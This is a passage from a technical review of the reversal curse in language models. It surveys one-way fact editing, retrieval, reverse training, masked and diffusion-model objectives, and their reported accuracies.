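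Larger language models usually have more layers and wider ones. The smallest GPT-3 model in the celebrity experiment has 24 layers and the largest has 96. If Wang and Sun are right, the extra depth makes reversal harder and the extra width only partly compensates, so there is no reason to expect a larger model to escape the curse. But their evidence is limited because ordinary transformers already score zero on named entities at every depth, so the decline with depth appears only in the special design. Their experiment also increased width by only two-thirds, whereas the largest GPT-3 is about twelve times as wide as the smallest.

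Wang and Sun also applied the design to a kind of arithmetic. A network trained on "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" should be able to conclude that Z equals 8. But Z appears in these facts only as an answer, so the network has to reverse the last fact before it can attach a value to Z. The design with memory layers reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.718, and ordinary transformers failed. On larger puzzles, with up to about 6,500 facts, it outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. The comparison is uneven because the small network had trained specifically on such problems.

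The design is not a practical remedy for language models. Its builders have to mark where each concept appears in the text, which is easy when every sentence consists of a subject, a relation and an object, but not in ordinary prose. The design enforces consistency only between subjects and answers. Its memory layer also relies on each concept having exactly one name, and Wang and Sun note that the layer would hinder learning if two names meant the same thing.

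### Edits that work in one direction

Research on editing facts in trained models helps locate one-way storage. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about where the Space Needle is. They added noise to the vectors for the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer recovered up to 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately.

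Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, uses this finding by adding a single key-value pair to one feed-forward matrix. The key is the pattern of activation at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value is a vector chosen to make the model answer "Paris" instead of "Seattle". On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the edit works only from the landmark to the city, so changing the model's answers in the other direction would require a second edit.

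Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, measured this on 4,694 false facts. For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England, so the edited model should rank Paris above London when asked for England's capital. After ROME edits, Llama 2 7B ranked the new answer above the original for 99.70% of the facts in the edited direction and 0.26% in reverse.

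The reverse test is demanding because London starts out much more probable than Paris, so a modest gain for Paris would not be enough to pass. The researchers therefore also compared the average log probability of the new answer before and after editing. It stayed the same or fell, as in the tests on invented celebrities. Reverse scores for ROME were no better in the larger models: 3.4% for GPT-2 XL, 2.8% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 0.2% for the first Llama 7B. These models differ in more than size, and the range of sizes is narrow.

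The edits did work in the forward direction. Earlier work that Ma, Gu and colleagues cite found that GPT-J, after editing with ROME, could answer 46.5% of questions that needed a further step from the new object. Llama 2 also agreed 40.8% of the time when asked whether the capital of England is Paris. Because that question contains "Paris", the model can start from the edited key, as it can when it tries each option in a multiple-choice test.

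Ma, Gu and colleagues tried to improve ROME by choosing a new value that brings the combined representation of the subject and relation close to the representation of the object, and vice versa. On Llama 2, this raised agreement on yes-or-no questions to 42.7% but reverse recall only to 0.28%. Reverse recall may have stayed low because the method still writes its change under the subject's key and adds nothing under the object's. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points to a similar risk in models that attend to text on both sides, where an edit fitted to one key may still fail on the reverse question.

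The family networks that Kim and colleagues trained show that an edit can carry over when the network represents relations in a suitable way. For each relation, the researchers looked for a matrix M such that sᵀMo is close to 1 when the relation holds between two people and close to 0 when it does not, where s and o are the network's internal representations of those people. In a network without the reversal curse, the matrices' accuracy at identifying the right relative peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9, while in a network with the curse it was little better than chance.

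Kim and colleagues then changed the husband in 50 facts, one at a time. Both kinds of network learned the new husband, but only the network without the curse also updated related facts, such as whose wife the woman was and who the children's father was. Across the networks, the accuracy of the matrices accounted for about 94% of the variance in how well edits carried over to related facts. This is a correlation in small networks with artificial data. The matrices also compare people only as the network reads their names, so they do not show whether the network represents a person in the same way when predicting the name.

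### How earlier questions affect retrieval

A model can also fail to retrieve a fact in the trained order. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals. They first trained one copy on facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short labels. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

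Both copies completed the new statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. The model still scored 64% on the list form when the first stage paired countries with the wrong capitals, and 90% when that stage covered currencies instead of capitals. The models learned how to respond to a form of request separately from the facts.

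Jang and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden state just before the answer, which they call the context state. In the copy that failed on list entries, they replaced this state with the one from the matching statement, and accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about another country worked almost as well, so the state was not supplying the answer. Shifting the context state only while the model learned the facts, with no intervention during the test, raised accuracy on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%.

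These experiments did not include reverse questions, but they show that a model can score zero on a fact it has learned well. Other results count against the idea that the reversal curse is the same sort of failure, in which the model has the reverse link but lacks practice in using it. Practice with request forms transferred easily to new facts, whereas practice with reverse questions did not, even when Wang and Sun gave their networks tens of thousands of named entities with facts in both directions. Without practice or intervention, Pythia-1.4B reached 26.6% on "The capital of X:", compared with 2.4% for the smaller version. Size may therefore help with unfamiliar wording, but controlled tests have not found that it helps with reversal.

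### Evidence that separates the two accounts

One-way editing fits both the weight-update and representation accounts. If an update stores the film under Barrington's key, both predict that a question starting from the film will not retrieve Barrington. The accounts are also partly compatible. The proofs for small models assume that what a model learns about B as an answer does not change how it responds to B as a prompt, and inconsistent representations would explain why this assumption holds in real models.

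Zhu and colleagues and Wang and Sun reach different results for models that give each entity a single vector. Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed, perpendicular vectors cannot learn reversal. Wang and Sun's one-layer transformer, which had trainable vectors, scored at least 0.823. Adding names to this kind of data reduced the score to zero. The relations and the supply of two-way examples were the same, so the failure cannot be due to a general inability of gradient descent to learn reversal. This is the strongest evidence for the representation account.

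Representing each entity with a single vector is not enough for a model to learn the reverse direction. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer network also had single-token entities, with vectors that changed during training, and it failed to do so. Its training set had only 140 two-way pairs, while Wang and Sun's smallest set had thousands. Each entity in its one-way pairs appeared only as a subject or only as an answer. In Wang and Sun's data, each test entity took part in six relations with randomly chosen directions, so nearly all of them appeared in training in both roles. No experiment has varied these features separately.

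The identity-bridge experiments by Ma and colleagues offer some support for the representation account, because the remedy worked less well for longer names, as Wang and Sun's account would predict. Sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" can also be seen as practice in binding, since they connect the name as the model reads it with the name as the model predicts it. But if they are, it is odd that the plainest version did not help.

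The family networks are the main evidence against a strict version of the representation account. They were ordinary transformers, and the shared family names should have caused severe entanglement, yet some of them avoided the reversal curse. The ones that did had a weight decay of at least 1. Wang and Sun normally used 0.25 and a lower learning rate, so weight decay shrank their networks' weights at most a twelfth as much per step. Stronger weight decay might have prevented the curse in some of their networks with named entities, although the networks without names avoided it without that change.

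The accounts also imply different effects of model size. Depth is irrelevant or untested in the weight-update proofs, while entanglement should make deeper models worse at reversal. Testing this in ordinary language models would require varying depth and width separately, using a training set on which the models reverse some facts but not all, such as the family data.

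## Remedies that change the training data

Whichever explanation is right, a developer can make a model answer a reverse question by adding training text that states the fact in the reverse order. This does not remove the reversal curse, so an evaluation of a remedy has to check whether the model inferred the reversed fact or learned it from text that stated it.

The clearest test of a remedy is whether the model can reverse facts without having seen them reversed in training. A developer could add reversed text for half of the facts in a training set and leave the other half in the forward direction only. The model has learned something general if it can then reverse facts from the forward-only half, but if it can reverse only the others, the added text supplied the answers. Paraphrases that keep the original order, like those in the 2023 celebrity experiment, do not supply the reverse.

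### Reversing the words of a text

Golovneva and colleagues call their remedy reverse training. They make a reversed copy of every training text, mix the copies with the originals, and train on both with ordinary next-token prediction. They compare the reversed copies to a second language. The model can distinguish the two languages by their syntax, and it still writes normal English when prompted in normal English.

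They tried four ways of reversing a text. The table shows each one applied to a sentence adapted from their example. The token version is for a tokenizer that splits "Pfeiffer" into "Pf" and "eiffer". The slashes stand for a special marker between segments.

| Reversal | Text the model trains on |
|---|---|
| None | Tom Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| By token | eiffer Pf Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
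| By word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise Tom |
| By word, with entities kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Tom Cruise |
| By random segment | Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse to Mary / was born / Tom Cruise |

To keep entities whole, a separate program first has to find the names in the text. Random segments need no such program, because the text is cut into pieces of between one and k tokens wherever the cuts happen to fall. The cuts change each time the text comes up in training, so a name split one time will often stay whole the next.

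In every reversed version, Cruise comes after Pfeiffer, so training teaches the model to predict his name from hers. But none of these texts describes him as her son in normal English. The model has to apply what it learned from the backward text to a question such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

The made-up codes on which standard training failed show why names need to stay intact. With word reversal, accuracy on the missing reversals was 95.8% for two-word codes, 16.9% for three-word codes and 2.0% for five-word codes. Keeping the codes whole gave 100% at every length. Random segments also gave 100% if they could be as long as the codes, but with segments of at most two words, accuracy on five-word codes was 22.7%. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that after word reversal the model has trouble converting between a name and its reversed form.

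The results on the invented biographies followed the word order of the reversed text even more closely. Given all six attributes of a person, a model trained with word reversal produced the right last name 99.3% of the time and the right full name 0.0% of the time. Its reversed text had turned "Anya Briar Forger" into "Forger Briar Anya", so the last name came first. When entities were kept whole, the name stayed in its normal order, and the model scored 99.0% on the full name and 0.3% on the last name alone.

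No version could name a person from a birth date, and the scores for full names were 0.0% or 0.1%. Many people share a birth date, but a model that had learned which birth date belonged to whom could still have been right about half the time. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, so the model learns to predict it from the whole set, never from the birth date alone. When the questions gave three attributes, a model trained with entities kept whole in the reversed text found the full name 87.8% of the time if it had trained on biographies and questions together, and 23.9% if the questions came in a later fine-tuning stage.

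### Reverse training on a trillion tokens

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 design. The reverse-training runs used 1 trillion tokens of text in both directions, for a total of 2 trillion training tokens. For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained two baselines on forward text only. The data-matched baseline used the same 1 trillion tokens and half the computation. The compute-matched baseline used 2 trillion tokens, so it had twice as much text to learn from.

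Finding names in a trillion tokens takes a lot of computation, so the version that kept entities whole did so for only 5% of the reversed text and used plain word reversal for the rest. In the test, each model had to name the parents of real celebrities, and the celebrities given their parents, after two worked examples and without fine-tuning. The model got a question right if any of its tries contained the answer. All figures are percentages.

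| Pretraining | Parent, 1 try | Parent, 10 tries | Celebrity, 1 try | Celebrity, 10 tries | Average on nine ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2 trillion tokens | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Reversed by token | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 48.1 |
| Reversed by word, 5% with whole entities | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
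| Reversed by random segment | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

The baseline with more text did better than every reverse-trained model on ordinary tasks, which covered reading, common sense and general knowledge. It led the random-segment model by 0.6 points. It was also the best at naming a parent in one try. On the reverse question, however, doubling the forward text raised accuracy only from 0.8% to 0.9%, while the model with some whole entities reached 3.6%.

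That accuracy is four times the baseline's, but the model still answers wrongly for 96% of the parents. Small models know little about celebrities' families in either direction, and accuracy was still rising when pretraining stopped, so a larger or longer run might have gained more. Nobody seems to have published such a run. For ordinary tasks, a developer with plenty of fresh text would do better to train on that than on reversed text. Reversal still helps when fresh text has run out, since all three reverse-trained models had higher average scores than the data-matched baseline.

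### Whether the model learns to reverse

Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned their own models and Llama 2 7B on the invented celebrities, this time reversing the fine-tuning text as well. The table shows reverse accuracy in percent. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in the first three rows had standard pretraining on 2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Text added in fine-tuning | Name-first facts | Description-first facts |
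|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | None | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.4B | Reversed, entities whole | 85.0 | 5.7 |
| 1.4B | Reversed, segments up to 25 tokens | 96.3 | 70.7 |
| 7B | None | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 7B | Reversed, entities whole | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| 7B | Reversed, segments up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |
| 1.4B with reverse pretraining | None | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Keeping entities whole solves most of the name questions but almost none of the description questions, because the program breaks up long phrases such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Random segments work for both if they are long enough. The 1.4-billion-parameter model produced 10.7% of the descriptions with segments of up to 5 tokens, 33.7% with up to 10, and 67.3% with up to 50. Forward accuracy hardly changed, and the remedy worked about as well at 7 billion parameters.

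The last row applies the test of untouched facts. This model had read a trillion tokens backward during pretraining, far more than the models in any other experiment. When it then learned new facts from ordinary text, it could not reverse them. Reverse training had taught it the reverse of the facts in its pretraining text, but not a general ability to reverse new ones. Pretraining that kept more names in their normal order might do better, since most of this model's reversed text had its names backward.

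### Chunks chosen by meaning

In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) first tested what a remedy needs to provide. They trained Llama 7B on 1,513 pairs of real celebrities and their parents, written in four forms. Two forms put the child first ("A's father is B" and "A is B's child") and two put the parent first ("B is A's father" and "B's child is A"). Each model then answered eight kinds of question, which varied the order and the relation word separately.

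Accuracy depended much more on the order of the names than on the relation word. Models scored between 63% and 99.8% when the question gave the name that came first in training, and below 10% when it gave the other name. A model trained on "A's father is B" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92.5% of the time, even though the question used the inverse relation. The lowest scores in the trained order came from models that had to name a father or mother after seeing only the word "child" in training, which does not specify which parent B is.

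Their remedy uses an assistant model, Vicuna 13B, to split each sentence into its smallest meaningful phrases. During training, each sentence has an equal chance of appearing with its phrases in the original order, reversed, or shuffled. Markers around the altered versions indicate the kind of text. An altered sentence replaces the original, so the number of training tokens stays about the same.

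For name-first facts about the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when the model had to name the person given a description. For description-first facts, where the model had to give the description from the name, Guo and colleagues measured how much of the expected description it reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 100. That score rose from 20 to 84. On the reversed instructions, the remedy raised reverse accuracy from 3% to 87% but lowered forward accuracy from 100% to 90%.

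The choice of phrases accounts for part of this result. When the researchers cut the instructions into pieces of a fixed length, from one to five words, reverse accuracy never exceeded 52%. The method thus gives reverse training a unit that fits descriptions as well as names. Golovneva and colleagues object that the cuts depend on the assistant model and its prompt, and that testing the method on short fine-tuning sentences does not show it would work on long pretraining documents. The method also supplies the reverse order for every test fact, so the 100% accuracy is not evidence of inference.

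### Letting a model write out the reverse

Models easily reverse facts given in their prompt, and a developer can use this ability to produce training text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* develops this idea with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It compares how the model handles the same facts after fine-tuning and with the training documents in its prompt.

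They used the invented celebrities and several collections whose nonsense words rule out help from pretraining. One collection has 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each appearing in 10 short articles. The model must choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the same sentence with "more". A larger collection describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences. It keeps the real-world structure of these categories but gives them invented names, such as "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals.

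On the celebrities, the model with all 3,600 training examples in its prompt was nearly perfect in the reverse direction, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers. Prompting had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons. The researchers suspected that the strange words made a long prompt harder to use, and the prompted model did do worse when they gave the celebrities nonsense names.

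Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in the collection about categories. These may not be exceptions to the curse, because the model could have inferred the answers from other sentences in the collection. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

To improve fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model write out what follows from the training text. In one prompt, the model was given a single sentence, along with examples, and had to write rephrasings and logical consequences. From "trillips are taller than zax", for instance, it should derive "zax are shorter than trillips". In another prompt, it was given the whole collection and had to write what follows from one document in combination with the rest. The researchers added the results to the fine-tuning set and split the documents into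 separate sentences. They suggest that without the split, a fact already visible a few sentences earlier is easy to predict, so the model learns less from it.

Fine-tuning on the enlarged set brought reverse accuracy on the celebrities close to that of the model given everything in its prompt, and it did better than prompting on several of the other tests. The advantage over plain fine-tuning also held for a smaller version, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The study included only these two models, so it provides little evidence about how the benefit changes with size.

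The model does infer the reverse here, but with the forward statement in its context. Fine-tuning then stores the reversed statement as it would any other sentence. This may be enough for a developer who only needs correct answers, but training on "A is B" still doesn't help the model with "B is A". Of the remedies that add training text, only the identity bridge of Ma and colleagues avoids stating the facts in reverse order.

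### Retrieving the text when the question comes

A system can also keep its training texts and put the relevant one in the prompt when someone asks, instead of preparing the reverse in advance. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Latent learning* on transformers trained from scratch. The title is a psychological term for learning something that is of no use at the time. In experiments from the 1920s onward, rats that were not thirsty wandered past water in a maze, and later, when they were thirsty, ran straight to it. The paper treats a fact's reverse as latent in the same sense.

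The training set had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The model saw all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, so only 200 reversals were missing. It could recall the forward versions of those 200 facts, and it could reverse a fact in its prompt. Its accuracy on the missing reversals was nevertheless close to zero. (Wang and Sun's networks did generalize from two-way examples when each entity had its own vector, but with at least 2,500 entities in those examples, so the result may depend on the variety of the data.)

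With retrieval, the model answered most of the missing reversals correctly. The researchers put the document with the forward fact in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did a much larger batch of ordinary training examples. The model also needed training examples that showed it how to use the retrieved document. In the main experiment, one eighth of the training examples did this by stating a fact and its reverse together. Without them, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

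The researchers simplified the task by picking the right document themselves, whereas a real system has to find it among millions. For reversal, this may be easier than it sounds, because a text search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds her name anywhere in a sentence. The search gets harder when the question describes an entity in words that the document does not use. Asking the model to recall the fact from its own weights is no substitute. When Guo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models five worked examples of recalling the forward fact and then reversing it, most reverse scores stayed below 6%.

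### What the remedies cost

Reverse training doubles the tokens per text, and the compute-matched baseline shows how well a model does when the same compute goes to standard training instead. Retrieval adds no compute to pretraining, but every answer takes more because the model must first read several documents. Writing out inferences requires running a language model over every document. The prompt that relates each document to all the others gave the best results on the collection about categories, but it cannot work for pretraining as it stands, because trillions of tokens do not fit in a prompt.

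Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that added reversals may also distort the statistics of language. Backward text is more obviously unnatural, but it is perhaps less harmful because the model can recognize it and keep it separate from normal writing. Written-out reversals look like any other sentence, so if the training data states every fact equally often in both orders, the model will wrongly learn that people write that way.

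Reordering the words also requires no knowledge of what the relation means. Reversing "dogs are mammals" produces "mammals are dogs", which would be false as ordinary English, but the model sees it marked as backward text. A rewriter has to know that "mother" becomes "child", that "taller" becomes "shorter", and that "dogs are mammals" becomes "mammals include dogs". A language model usually gets this right, but any mistake it makes enters the training data as a fact.

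Rewriting the training data also requires guessing which questions people will ask. Lampinen and colleagues consider this the main weakness of preparing the answers during training, and retrieval avoids it. Even the six attributes in the biographies can be combined into 63 sets of clues that a question might use, and a model that could name a person from all six could not do so from the birth date alone.

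Backward copies of the pretraining text include even facts that occur only once, although it is unclear how much a model learns from a single backward mention. Rewriting with a language model is too expensive to apply to everything, so a developer has to guess which facts to rewrite, which is hardest for rare facts. The developer would probably start with the facts that people ask about most, but those are the most likely to occur in both orders already.

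## Remedies that change the training objective

A developer can also keep the training text the same and change which parts of it the model predicts. In masked training, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. A sentence that mentions Daphne Barrington before her film can then train the model to predict her name from the film.

### Two ways to write the same probability

By the chain rule of probability, the probability that A and B occur together has two equivalent forms:

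p(A, B) = p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B)

True probabilities satisfy p(A) p(B | A) = p(B) p(A | B), but a language model estimates each conditional probability separately, and nothing in its design makes the two products equal. Left-to-right training on "A is B" improves the estimates of p(A) and p(B | A), but the answer to the reverse question depends on p(A | B), which this training never uses.

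In principle, a model could compute p(A | B) from the first product using Bayes' rule, but without a list of options it would have to evaluate every name it has learned.

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) extends the argument to longer texts. The chain rule can express a text's probability as a product of conditional probabilities, with one product for each order in which the tokens can be predicted. A model has the factorization curse if it assigns the same text different probabilities depending on the order. The reversal curse is one case of this broader failure. For example, a model that has memorized a database of soccer players, with each name before the player's details, may be unable to find a player from a position and a nationality.

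### Hiding a random share of the text

Kitouni and colleagues propose an objective that treats all orders alike. For each training text, they pick a masking rate at random between 0 and 100%, hide that share of the tokens, and train the model to predict them from the rest. For a text with only two tokens, A and B, this makes the following average as large as possible:

½ [log p(A) + log p(B)] + ½ [log p(A | B) + log p(B | A)]

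Both forms of the chain rule are in this average, with equal weight.

BERT, an older masked model from Google, hides a fixed 15% of tokens. The chance of hiding every token of a four-token name is about 1 in 2,000 at that rate, compared with 1 in 5 at a random rate. When part of the name is visible, the model can infer the rest from it. The table compares random-rate masking with next-token prediction on three kinds of facts, in percent.

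| Facts | Next-token, forward | Next-token, reverse | Random-rate masking, forward | Random-rate masking, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of made-up codes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Real facts from Wikipedia | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

Fixed-rate masking removed the gap between directions on the codes but scored only about 20% in each.

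The result for birth dates is notable because reverse training had failed on that question. Random masking can leave any combination of attributes visible, including the birth date alone. But learning is slow, and reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 training steps, long after forward accuracy had reached 100%, perhaps because masking rarely hides the name while leaving the date visible.

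Kitouni and colleagues also checked for over-reversal, using statements that linked three codes in a chain, A to B to C. A model that treated the links as symmetric would confuse what comes before B with what comes after it. The masked model made no such errors. An ordinary model trained on unmarked reversed copies gave the wrong neighbor 44% of the time, but adding markers around the reversed text fixed this.

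The models trained from scratch had only about 100 million parameters, and all of them did poorly on the Wikipedia facts. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral 7B with next-token prediction. It scored 21% forward and 5.2% in reverse, and the reverse score was about the same as at the start of fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that scale does not solve the problem. The controlled comparisons across sizes are better evidence for that claim, because Mistral 7B is a single larger model with a different training history.

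### Adapting ordinary models

Lv and colleagues ran a fairer test of the training objective by keeping the model and the facts the same. They used GLM, which supports both next-token prediction and a form of masked training called blank infilling, and fine-tuned two sizes of it on the invented celebrities with each objective. In blank infilling, the model writes out a hidden stretch of text while attending to the words on both sides.

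Llama does not support blank infilling, but a method called BICO gives it similar training. BICO lets each token attend in both directions and hides 15% of the tokens. Half of the training steps still use next-token prediction, which preserves the model's ability to continue a text. At test time, the model works like any other Llama. The table gives percent accuracy on name-first facts.

| Model | Next-token, forward | Next-token, reverse | Masked training, forward | Masked training, reverse |
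|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | 69.3 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM 10B | 72.0 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama 7B | 67.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Llama 13B | 58.7 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 71.7 |

The training objective mattered far more than model size. The larger GLM did worse than the smaller one in the reverse direction, while the larger Llama did slightly better. BICO's success also shows that a fixed 15% masking rate can work, at least when the model is already pretrained and sees each fact in many phrasings.

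Neither method solved the problem for description-first facts. BICO raised the probability of the right description but hardly changed the number of correct answers. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models learned during pretraining to associate one name with many possible descriptions. The gains were also small on more practical tasks. On math problems that required finding a missing quantity from the answer, accuracy rose from 5.3% with next-token training to 6.5% with BICO.

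Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*, found a way to do masked training without changing how the model attends to text. The prompt contains a copy of the training text with some words hidden, and they train the model to write out the original. For example, the prompt might contain "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the model has to write the full sentence, including Barrington's name. Because the film's title is already in the prompt when the model predicts her name, ordinary next-token prediction trains the step from film to director.

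Pan and colleagues report that this made ordinary models resistant to the reversal curse and let them answer questions about new facts without the training on paraphrases they otherwise needed. In effect, the masked copy puts B before A, as reversed training text does, but the developer does not have to identify the entities or rewrite the relation.

### Diffusion language models

Some developers use masked training from the start. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens with a random masking rate, an objective much like the one Kitouni and colleagues studied. To answer a question, it starts with a fully hidden response and predicts all the hidden tokens at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the others again, and repeats. Such models are called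 masked diffusion models, by analogy with image generators that gradually turn noise into a picture.

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of neighboring lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model received one line and had to give either the next line or the previous one, without fine-tuning for the task. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
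| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

Poems are a good test of the reversal curse because people nearly always quote their lines in the same order, whereas web pages state many other facts in both orders. LLaDA scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o at producing the previous line, even though it scored far lower at producing the next one. GPT-4o, presumably much larger than Qwen2.5 7B, did better than Qwen on next lines and slightly worse on previous lines.

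The three models had different training data, so the test can't isolate the effect of the objective. It also measures recall of a memorized sequence, not the ability to invert a relation. A model that reasons before answering might use only forward recall, reciting the poem from the beginning and stopping just before the given line.

### Why filling in blanks can transfer

Jeon and colleagues point out that the masking objective does not fully explain LLaDA's success. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill a blank before B, whereas the reverse question requires it to fill a blank after B. Learning one prediction need not improve the other.

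Their explanation uses a masked model with one attention layer. When B is visible, it adds this amount to the score of A as the answer for the blank:

α × Y(A, B)

The weight Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. In most modern transformers, a token's position affects α but not Y. Training on "____ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model can use the same weight when the blank comes after B. In an ordinary one-layer model, training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) instead, which doesn't help with the reverse question.

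The model must still attend from the blank to B when B is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores on the two sides are positively correlated. For RoPE, the usual way current models represent position, the correlation is at least 0.34 on average at distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes that the model's internal vectors vary in a particular way, which Jeon and colleagues say nobody has established for practical models. For ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance, the correlation is exactly 1.

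Jeon and colleagues' experiments with one-layer models fit this account. They trained the models on ten-token sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. All the models learned the forward order almost perfectly, but reverse accuracy was 99.8% with ALiBi, 43.1% with RoPE, and 11.5% with an older method that adds position to the token's vector and so makes Y depend on position.

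BICO provides some indirect support. It gives a later token the same position code as an earlier token at the same distance, which makes attention in the two directions as similar as possible. Lv and colleagues introduced this change because Llama had never attended to later tokens during pretraining, and BICO worked less well without the change.

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, on facts stated in only one order. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. T-REx is a collection of facts about many kinds of entities.

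| Training facts | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Child, then parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 |
| T-REx | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 |

The ordinary models in the same experiment mostly scored below 4% in reverse. For parents and children, the forward and reverse gradients in both diffusion models pointed in similar directions, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent", or how it avoids reversing statements that it shouldn't. Dream's result on T-REx may be weaker because its developers built it from an ordinary left-to-right model.

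### Diffusion models that still fail

LLaDA and Dream have reverse scores well above zero but well below their forward scores. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) conclude that diffusion models still have the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then on matching questions and answers in the same direction. They also tested their own remedy, called DiffER. Scores are in percent.

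| Question | Direction | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Forward | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Whose child is A? | Forward | 24.5 | 28.1 |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7 | 49.8 |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9 | 26.3 |

Direction can't be the only problem, because LLaDA did as badly on a reworded forward question as on the harder of the two reverse questions. It did better on the reverse question whose form was closer to that of the training data.

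LLaDA failed much more clearly on facts about companies and their chief executives. After training on "A's CEO is B", it answered 83.7% of the forward questions but only about 0.3% of the reverse ones. According to He and colleagues, an imbalance in the data caused this failure. The training procedure may also have contributed, because the researchers hid only the answers in the question-and-answer stage, so the model practiced predicting B from A and never A from B. That stage lasted 50 passes through the data, compared with 3 for the original statements.

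About 27% of the errors in a first set of tests were fragments or distortions of the right name, as when LLaDA wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. Such errors can happen when a model fills in the pieces of a name in separate steps.

DiffER hides names as whole units, adds reversed statements for 200 of the pairs, and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation, as in "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ____". This raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" by 3.1 points. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of all 1,513 pairs, so the test probably included the 200 pairs that the model had seen reversed. The model could have learned all 47 of the added correct answers from the reversed statements.

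### One fact or two entries

Masked training could succeed because the model forms a single representation of the fact, usable in either direction, or because it learns the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using two kinds of masked training.

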